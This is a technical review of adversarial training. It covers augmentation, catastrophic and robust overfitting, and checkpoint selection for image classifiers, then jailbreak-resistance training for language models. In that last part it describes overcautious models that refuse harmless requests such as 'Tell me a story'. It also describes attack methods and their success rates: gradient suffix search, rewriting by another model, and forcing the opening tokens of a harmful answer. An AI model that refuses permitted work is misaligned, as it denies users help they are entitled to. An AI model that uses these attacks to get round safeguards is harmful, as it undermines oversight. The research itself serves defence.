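Generated images can do more than altered copies, because they add new examples. The usual method is to produce a large collection, give each image a label, and fill half of every training batch with generated images and half with real ones. With the same network, WRN-34-10, Li and Spratling list these results under AutoAttack:

| Extra data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
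|---|---|---|
| None | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| None, with their augmentation and two kinds of weight smoothing | 89.00% | 58.16% |
| 500,000 real, unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 10 million generated images | 87.00% | 60.60% |

Ten million generated images gave one point more robust accuracy than 500,000 real ones, but lower clean accuracy. Good augmentation with weight smoothing came within two and a half points without any extra data. The result for generated images dates from 2022 and is no longer the record. The results come from different research groups, so small differences may reflect other settings.

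Generated images also have practical drawbacks. Adding as many generated images as real ones to each batch doubles the computation per step. A good generator may not exist for the project's kind of data, and training one takes a lot of computation. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues left generated images out of their CIFAR-100 experiments for this reason. A generator can also produce images that don't match their labels, so someone should check a sample from each class before training the model.

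### A method that stopped working with augmentation

Augmentation can change whether another method helps. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) developed a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. It uses a generative model to estimate how quickly images become less typical of the data in each direction, and discourages the network from reacting strongly to changes in those directions. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested it with AutoAttack at a budget of 8.

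| Augmentation | Without the regulariser | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% | +7.4 |
| Flips | 28.7% | 30.0% | +1.3 |
| Flips and crops | 34.4% | 25.7% | −8.7 |

Flips and crops alone raised robust accuracy by 12.4 points and clean accuracy by about seven. Adding them turned the regulariser from helpful to harmful. The same reversal appeared under an attack that doesn't use gradients, where adding the regulariser to the fully augmented training lowered accuracy from 49% to 38%. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation.

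Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the generative model modelled the augmented images poorly because they hadn't adapted it to such images. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test this, and that the strength of the penalty could also explain the loss. They used the same strength throughout, so retuning it might recover some of it.

The baseline was also weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% with a ResNet-18 under the same kind of attack, 14 points above the best result in Kozyra and Reinert's study, which used Adam and a weight decay of 0.0001. Both choices tend to reduce robustness on this dataset, so the 12-point gain from flips and crops may be smaller in a well-tuned project.

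The augmentation raised robust accuracy, and the regulariser removed most of that gain. Robust accuracy still rose from 22.0% to 25.7% between the first and last models, so a developer who compared only those two might credit the regulariser. Separating the two effects takes four runs: neither method, each one alone, and both together.

### What to try first

The following order suits an image classifier that will have adversarial training.

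1. Train one model without augmentation and one with flips and crops. Flip half of the images and crop all of them. Leave out flips if a mirrored image can mean something different, as with veins or written text.
2. Turn on weight averaging before judging anything else, since some augmentations only show their benefit with it. It needs almost no extra computation.
3. Add CutMix or CutOut, one at a time, after the flips and crops and before the attack. Try probabilities of 50% and 100%. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues needed 330 training runs on CIFAR-10 to cover ten probabilities, which few projects can afford under adversarial training.
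4. Tune the strength for the network in use. Start with a small CutOut square or weak blending on a small network, and increase it until robust accuracy on held-out images stops rising.
5. Add variety before adding more strength, for example by using several mild alterations instead of one severe one.
6. Consider generated images last, if the remaining gap justifies the cost.

At each step, the developer should compare the model with one given the same adversarial training without the augmentation being tested, using AutoAttack on the best version of each. Three runs of each are a sensible minimum. In Li and Spratling's experiments, robust accuracy typically varied by a few tenths of a point between runs, but for some schemes by half a point or more, which is as large as several of the gains in their table. If the model has another regulariser or defence, the developer should test it again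 with and without the new augmentation.

A project that lacks the resources for adversarial training should use classical augmentation where it suits the data, and should not use MixUp or CutMix without classical augmentation. Before adding MixUp or CutMix to improve clean accuracy, the developer should compare the robustness of a model trained with classical augmentation alone to that of a model trained with both. The adversarial perturbations in this test should be small enough that a model trained without augmentation still classifies some images correctly.

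## Watching the run and deciding when to stop

Even with good settings, data and attacks, a model can gain robustness and then lose it later in training. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on one-step attacks loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new data declines slowly while robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising. A developer who logs only the training loss and clean accuracy can miss both problems, because these metrics often improve while robustness falls.

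### Why a one-step attack stops finding bad inputs

One-step attacks make adversarial training much faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used one to train a CIFAR-10 network to 46% robust accuracy in 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups reached 51% but took 69 minutes. The one-step attack was a version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget at once, which is sure to be the worst allowed change only if the loss is linear within the budget.

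Suppose the loss bends instead, and a change of size $\delta$ in the attack's direction raises it by

$$g\delta - c\delta^2$$

where $g$ is the slope at the original image and $c$ is the amount of bending. If $c$ is zero, the loss is highest at the edge of the budget, where FGSM lands. If $c = g/\epsilon$, the rise at the edge is zero and the peak is halfway, at $\epsilon/2$. With a budget of 8, FGSM jumps to 8 and gains nothing, while PGD with steps of 2 climbs to the peak at 4. Training on the FGSM image does nothing about that peak, because the loss at 8 is already low. The model is then learning from images that are hardly harder than clean ones.

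Real networks show the same pattern. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes tended to lie further inside the budget than on a healthy one. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures how much the loss bends using "gradient alignment", the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 when the loss is straight. Around epoch 23 of a CIFAR-10 run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

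They also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with four filters (small pattern detectors). One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks a collapse in robustness that took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack and PGD had begun to point in different directions 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. An epoch has about 380 batches, so a check at the end of each epoch can miss that warning.

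Pan argues that once robustness has collapsed, the training loss does almost nothing to push the optimiser back. Moving from an average of recent weights to the collapsed weights changed the loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. The loss may change so little partly because of the heavy label smoothing in this setup. With smoothing of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss can't go below about 1.44, and a model that gives every class equal probability has a loss of only 2.30, so even large changes in the model show up as small percentage changes in the loss.

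### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) described a related failure four years before Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. An ImageNet network trained on FGSM images classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 8, but only 76.6% of clean ones, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

They attribute this to FGSM using the correct label to compute the gradient, which changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. They called this label leaking. It disappeared with multi-step attacks, and with a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the model rates least likely, which doesn't require the correct label. With that one-step attack, accuracy was 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. They advise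 against testing with FGSM based on the correct label, and suggest using the model's own prediction instead.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer, with the one-step changes acting as weak triggers that identify the class. Their remedies include fine-tuning the collapsed network, reinitialising part of it, and penalising unusually large weights. The overgrown filter in the four-filter network fits this account, so the backdoor and the bending loss may describe the same failure.

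Kurakin and colleagues also provide a rare comparison with a model that had no adversarial training. Training on the least-likely-class attack lowered accuracy from 26.4% to 23.5% under one multi-step attack, but raised it from 1.8% to 3.0% under a stronger one. An attacker would choose the stronger attack, so this is weak evidence of harm. On CIFAR-10, a model whose accuracy under attack collapses to 0% loses the whole gain from adversarial training and ends up about as robust as a model given standard training.

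### What triggers the collapse

The attack's starting point and step size matter most. Wong and colleagues report these robust accuracies for one-step training at a budget of 8:

| Starting point | Step size | End of training | Stopped before the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 0.00% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8 | 44.01% | no collapse |
| Random | 10 | 46.06% | no collapse |
| Random | 16 | 0.00% | 40.38% |

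One proposed explanation for why a random start helps is that it makes the attacked images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that every pixel always moved by the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety wasn't necessary.

They argue that a random start helps because it makes the changes smaller. If each pixel starts at a random point within the budget $\epsilon$, takes a step $\alpha$ and returns to the budget if it has left it, the typical (root-mean-square) change is

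$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the change is about 7.1. With a step of 16, every pixel ends at the edge of the budget and the change is 8, which fits the collapse in the last row of the table. Smaller changes help because the error from ignoring the bend in the loss grows with the square of the distance. With early stopping, FGSM without a random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy at a step of 7 and 36.4% at a step of 8, while FGSM with a random start reached 45.6%.

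*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests instead that random starts help a run recover after it begins to collapse. Plain FGSM training collapsed several times but also kept its robustness when the program switched to PGD for a few batches each time. Both explanations could be true, since smaller changes could make collapses rarer and random starts could make them easier to reverse.

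Whether training collapses also depends on the perturbation budget and the length of the run. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6, and random starts extended this to 9. At 10, robust accuracy was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, so a setting that works in a short trial can still fail in the full run. Two-step PGD can also collapse at larger budgets.

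### Preventing a collapse

The simplest remedy is a smaller step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports no collapse with a step of 4, but that step uses only half of a budget of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead add a penalty called GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment, to keep the loss closer to linear. It prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

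*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods with the same network, data and training schedule. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over three runs. Plain FGSM doesn't score zero because the results are from the checkpoint with the best ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
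| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 |
| Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 |
| Larger random start (N-FGSM) | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 |
| Start from earlier attacks (FGSM-PGI) | 49.9 ± 0.1% | 44 |
| Less label information (LIET) | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 |

LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training, which is close to what Kurakin and colleagues recommended. It almost matched PGD training in just over a third of the time. On this evidence, LIET or FGSM-PGI is a better choice for a developer with limited computing power than a plain random start, whose results varied by several points between runs.

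Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights during the run and, after each epoch, measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of a collapse lowered it by at least 9.6 points.

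The underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this reset and in none of four with it, and reached 50.45% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, which was too late because the average was already damaged, and it finished at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset also failed with plain FGSM training, where the average lost its robustness too. Four runs are too few to rule out occasional collapses, and another dataset or budget would need its own threshold.

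### A log of a collapse

The figures below are invented. The run uses plain FGSM with a step size and budget of 8, and every accuracy is measured on the same 1,000 held-out images.

| Epoch | Clean | FGSM | Three-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| 18 | 72% | 47% | 51% | 43% |
| 19 | 72% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| 20 | 73% | 47% | 51% | 43% |
| 21 | 79% | 70% | 72% | 12% |
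| 22 | 83% | 86% | 84% | 0% |
| 23 | 84% | 88% | 86% | 0% |

The developer should stop at epoch 21 and return to the weights from epoch 20. Every column except ten-step PGD improves at epoch 21, so someone who hadn't logged it would keep training. From epoch 22, accuracy under FGSM is higher than clean accuracy, which is a clear sign of label leaking. Accuracy under three-step PGD is also misleading, as it was in Pan's run, where it rose to 86% during the collapse.

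Continuing from epoch 20 with the same attack risks another collapse. The developer should reduce the step size to 7 or switch to one of the better one-step methods, and use PGD if that fails. Keeping epoch 20 as the final model would lose much of the possible gain, because the learning rate has not yet come down. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, models from runs stopped before a collapse had about 71% clean accuracy, compared with 84% for the best one-step run, and were six to seven points less robust.

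### Robust overfitting

PGD training usually avoids the sudden collapse, but it can still lose robustness slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Over the same period, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%.

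They saw the same decline on other datasets. The budget was 8, except on ImageNet, where it was 4.

| Dataset | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result came from further training of a published model, and its final accuracy varied by several points from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10, even 48.6% robust accuracy is far above what standard training achieves, so robust overfitting there loses some of the gain from adversarial training but still leaves the model more robust than standard training would.

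Robust overfitting also has a different cause from catastrophic overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting shows up even on the training images when they are tested with a stronger attack, while robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, under the same attack used in training. A one-step run can have either problem. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step to 7 to prevent a collapse, robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that GradAlign prevented the collapse but not a slight decline in longer runs.

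Rice and colleagues tried several remedies on a smaller network. Stopping early, based on 1,000 held-out images, gave 53.1% robust accuracy. When they trained to the end, the best weight decay gave 44.8%, MixUp 50.9% and CutOut 51.2%. Only extra unlabelled data clearly improved on early stopping, with 59.8% at the best checkpoint. Even then, accuracy varied a lot between epochs and averaged 52.9% at the end. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the robust accuracy curve smoother, but accuracy still declined and its peak was lower. Wider networks were more robust, but their robust accuracy also declined.

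### Early stopping and claims of progress

Early stopping also changed how researchers judged newer methods. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained the same kind of network with ordinary PGD, kept its best checkpoint and got 57.7% under the same kind of attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES had come from comparing its early checkpoint with a late PGD checkpoint.

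Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training. That was true under the attacks of the time, but it probably underrates TRADES. Pang and colleagues later compared TRADES with PGD training under AutoAttack, using equal weight decay, and TRADES was still about two points ahead.

The 56.6% for TRADES and the 57.7% for PGD training both come from checkpoints chosen using the test set, which can inflate results. The effect seems small here, because on the smaller network, choosing with the test set gave 53.3%, 0.2 points more than choosing with held-out images.

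### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging, which makes some augmentations more useful, also reduces robust overfitting. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, PGD training reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it, for almost no extra computation. The two runs may also have differed in label smoothing, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

Averaging delays the decline but doesn't stop it, because older weights gradually count for less in the average, as Rebuffi and colleagues point out. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that averaging did not reliably prevent robust overfitting across different starting epochs and decay rates. Both settings therefore need tuning, and the averaged model needs its own column in the log.

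Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store averages of the signals passing through them. These stored values can be wrong for the averaged weights. Pan found that an averaged model with outdated values did no better than guessing, and in the study of the collapse recomputed the values on 4,096 training images before each test.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) attacks the weights as well as the images. If $\rho(w)$ is the loss on attacked images with weights $w$, training solves

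$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v), \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\lVert w_l\rVert \text{ for every layer } l$$

The program looks for the small change $v$ in the weights that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worse point. This favours flat regions, where small changes in the weights raise the loss only slightly. The change in each layer is limited to a fraction $\gamma$ of the norm of that layer's weights. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can move by at most 0.2. Finding $v$ takes extra computation, so it is better to try weight averaging first.

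### Why robust accuracy declines

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* lists two commonly suspected causes, sharp minima and the memorisation of examples that the network can't learn robustly. The 2021 paper on label noise attributes the problem to the labels. An attack can make a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog, but the program still trains the network to answer "cat" with full confidence, and late in training the network starts to memorise these label errors. Training with softer labels from another model, with tuned settings, kept the gap between the best and final checkpoints close to zero.

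*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that networks first learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later forget them in favour of features specific to one class. It found the same but more extreme forgetting after catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting was mild at a budget of 2 and worse at larger ones. The label explanation fits that pattern equally well, because larger changes make the original label less accurate.

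*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the usual min-max formulation, in which the attacker and the developer use the same loss. It proposes that the attacker instead maximise a wrong class's lead over the right one, while the developer still minimises an ordinary loss. This change eliminated robust overfitting in the paper's experiments.

None of these successes settles the question, since a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Early stopping works whichever explanation is right.

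### A log of a slow decline

These figures are also invented. The run uses ten-step PGD for training and testing, and cuts the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150.

| Epoch | Learning rate | PGD, training images | PGD, held-out images | Clean, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 49% | 46% | 79% |
| 101 | 0.01 | 57% | 52% | 82% |
| 103 | 0.01 | 60% | 53% | 83% |
| 106 | 0.01 | 63% | 52% | 83% |
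| 111 | 0.01 | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| 126 | 0.01 | 75% | 48% | 84% |
| 151 | 0.001 | 84% | 46% | 84% |

The developer should stop at epoch 111 and keep the weights from epoch 103. The one-point drop at epoch 106 could be chance, but by epoch 111 accuracy on held-out images has fallen by three points while accuracy on the training images has risen by seven. Stopping before epoch 100 would have missed most of the gain, which came just after the learning rate dropped.

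A stronger training attack is unlikely to help, because the current one still works. For the next run, the developer should add weight averaging, then stronger augmentation or unlabelled data, and check whether the peak on held-out images rises.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The developer should set aside about 1,000 images before training, test the model on them with ten-step PGD after every epoch, and save the weights each time. For CIFAR-10, this adds about 2% to the gradient computations of ten-step PGD training and about 10% to those of FGSM training. Wong and colleagues used even less computation to check for catastrophic overfitting, running five-step PGD on a single batch of training images. Their check can't detect robust overfitting, which doesn't show on training data.

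Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the most robust checkpoint. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that the most robust checkpoint is often not the most accurate one, as in the invented log above.

Selecting a checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD can also yield a model that is not robust at all. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a method called ELLE averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. These figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Pan also reports a collapsed run in which accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared. The developer should run AutoAttack on the held-out images for the best few checkpoints, including at least one from well before the peak in case the later ones have collapsed.

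A collapse after the chosen checkpoint does not damage the saved model. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes such a collapse for one of its settings on CIFAR-100, and still recommends a stronger setting for that dataset. That is sensible, because the collapse might come before the peak with another random seed.

The untreated model needs the same selection rule, because its robustness can also peak early, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues. In those experiments, comparing the treated model's best checkpoint with the untreated model's last checkpoint would have overstated the benefit of treatment by about 15 points.

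## Adversarially training language models

An attacker can change an image's pixels by any small amount, but can change a prompt only by swapping, adding or removing whole tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $6\times10^{44}$ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt, far too many to search. A jailbreak can also be any text, so there is no fixed limit on the attacker's changes to train against.

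The right response also depends on the request, since the model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If the training data contains only attacks, refusing is always correct, and the model can learn to refuse everything. Many methods therefore minimise a loss with three parts:

$$-\log p(r\mid x') \;+\; \log p(h\mid x') \;-\; \log p(a\mid u)$$

Here $x'$ is an attacked harmful prompt, $r$ a refusal, $h$ a harmful answer, $u$ a harmless prompt and $a$ a helpful answer to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful.

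### Collected, perturbed and generated prompts

The simplest source of attacked prompts is other people's jailbreaks. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to find jailbreak tactics in real chatbot conversations and sorted them into about 5,700 kinds. Another language model then combined two to seven tactics at a time to disguise harmful requests. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 prompts with answers. Because the dataset is fixed, training on it is data augmentation rather than adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples, with and without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The added data cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 59.1% to 3.1%, and that of a separate collection of jailbreaks from 66.0% to 14.0%.

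Adversarial training is slow if every new attack requires a search for real tokens. R2D2, an early method of this kind, needed about 2,570 passes through the model to attack one prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) instead attacks the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so the attack can take small gradient steps, as PGD does, and ten steps need only 20 passes.

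The altered embeddings don't correspond to text that anyone could type, but training on them still protected models against attacks that use real text. On Mistral-7B, an attack that uses gradients to search for an adversarial suffix succeeded on 35 of 40 requests before training and 7 after. In a variant of the method, training without the altered embeddings changed the number of successes by only one, so the protection came from the altered embeddings. Latent adversarial training instead alters activations in the model's hidden layers.

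Both methods search around each training prompt, but the prompts come from a small fixed list. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why trained models still fail when someone merely translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training, generates new prompts with a diffusion language model. Such a model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can start from a harmful answer and produce prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and perturbed the embeddings of those 16 during training.

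They prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Here $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the two kinds of prompt differ, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the two losses could differ by 0.6. The guarantee is weak unless the generator is very good, and nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts well enough to check whether it is.

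The table gives their attack success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. "Any attack" also counts repeated sampling of the unaltered request. The last column gives the share of prompts answered on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Random edits | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
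|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Perturbed activations (latent) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts, perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Every trained model resisted each of these attacks at least slightly better than the untreated model, so none of the methods did harm here. But the first two methods did poorly against generated prompts, and only the combination in the last row worked well against every attack.

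That comparison favours distributional training, because the generated prompts in the test came from the same diffusion model and method as its training prompts. The other models were not trained on such prompts. Against the suffix search, distributional training did slightly worse than training on perturbed embeddings alone. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, later retested the released model with their own versions of the attacks. Rewriting by another model succeeded 38% of the time instead of 8%, and the share of cases in which any attack succeeded rose from 36% to 47%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, that share rose from 18% to 44%.

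### What a larger model changes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to attack, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most experiments used two-way classification, because it gives a clear right answer and even tiny models can do some of the tasks. The six tasks were to spot spam, rate film reviews, compare passwords, compare word lengths, and pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the prompt.

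Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Robustness increased steadily with size in the one test that used chat models, which had already received safety training.

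Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but more computation. The computation for a training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a round takes nearly 900 times as much with 6.7 billion parameters as with 7.6 million. To match the smaller model's total computation, the larger one would have to reach the same robustness in about a nine-hundredth of the rounds, which is impossible in runs of about 60 rounds.

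At every model size, attackers could keep their success rate constant by increasing their computation more slowly than the developer did. For example, if the computation an attacker needs grew with the square root of the developer's, doubling the training computation would force the attacker to use only 41% more. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

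Robustness also depended on where the attacker put the added tokens. After training on suffixes, large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through the prompt, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens at the start of the prompt, and a developer who tested only suffixes would miss this weakness.

Training on perturbed embeddings can bring equally narrow gains. Xhonneux and colleagues used it to cut the success rate of the suffix search on Phi-3-mini from 25% to 5%, but an attack that uses another model to rewrite the request still succeeded 40% of the time, the same as before training. On Mistral-7B, the rewriting attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

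### Refusing harmless requests

The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 plainly harmless requests, although it did well on standard knowledge tests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely whether it could tell one. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which nearly all harmful requests were phrased as commands, so the model learned to refuse commands even when they were harmless.

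The usual tests missed the problem because evaluators used the chat template (the markers that tell a model a user is speaking) for safety tests but not for knowledge tests, so the model was prone to refusing only during the safety tests. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while the original chat model refused none.

Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how to prevent this. They trained the same model with different parts of WildJailbreak, a dataset of direct and disguised harmful requests, along with harmless prompts that resemble each kind. The first three columns of results give attack success rates.

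| Safety data added | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Other jailbreaks | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

The model trained only on harmful data refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. On XSTest, it refused 10.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds of data. The difference was small because XSTest contains direct questions and no disguised ones. Developers therefore need harmless test prompts in the style of each attack used in training.

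Leaving out the harmless prompts also raised the success rate of other jailbreaks from 14.0% to 36.7%. One plausible reason is that harmless look-alikes force the model to judge what a prompt asks for rather than how it is written. The model trained without them may also have had less safety data in total.

### A single memorised refusal

A model that refuses the right requests may still have learned very little about refusing. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from the distributionally trained Qwen2.5-14B, 99.66% were identical, whereas the original model had given 99,699 different answers. On XSTest, every flat refusal from the trained model read "Sorry, I can't do that." Training had made this sentence more likely and other ordinary refusals almost impossible.

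The researchers forced each model to begin its response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, which an attacker can do with any model whose weights are public. Within eight forced tokens, the distributionally trained model no longer refused directly. It usually stopped or fell into repetitive nonsense, and occasionally it complied. Nonsense is safer than a harmful answer, so this doesn't show that training did harm, but the model had not learned to go back to refusing once a harmful answer had begun.

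Ordinary tests can miss this for a simple reason. Let $r(w)$ be the probability that the model ends up refusing after it has written the opening $w$, and let $\pi(v\mid w)$ be the probability that its next token is $v$. Then

$$r(w)=\sum_v \pi(v\mid w)\,r(w\oplus v)$$

where $w\oplus v$ is the opening with $v$ added. Suppose the model starts complying only once in 1,000 answers. Whether it always or never recovers from that start changes its overall refusal rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An attacker who can force the start bypasses the other 999 cases. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss although one always recovers and the other never does. The proof treats the probabilities after each opening as independent, whereas a real network shares weights between them, so it shows only that such training doesn't guarantee recovery.

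Their remedy, adversarial self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the original request, which it usually refuses. At each token of a harmful answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections in the middle of its own mistakes. If $K$ is the total expected difference between the two over the rest of the answer (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), the recovery probabilities satisfy

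$$|r_{\text{student}}-r_{\text{teacher}}|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

With $K=0.02$ and a teacher that recovers 90% of the time, the student must recover at least 80% of the time. With $K=2$, the bound is too loose to guarantee any recovery. The training loss used in practice only approximates $K$.

The new method kept more refusals than distributional training at every forced length tested. The table compares the released distributional models with the self-distilled ones under the same attacks.

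| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untreated | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distributional | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distilled | 14% | 31.2% |
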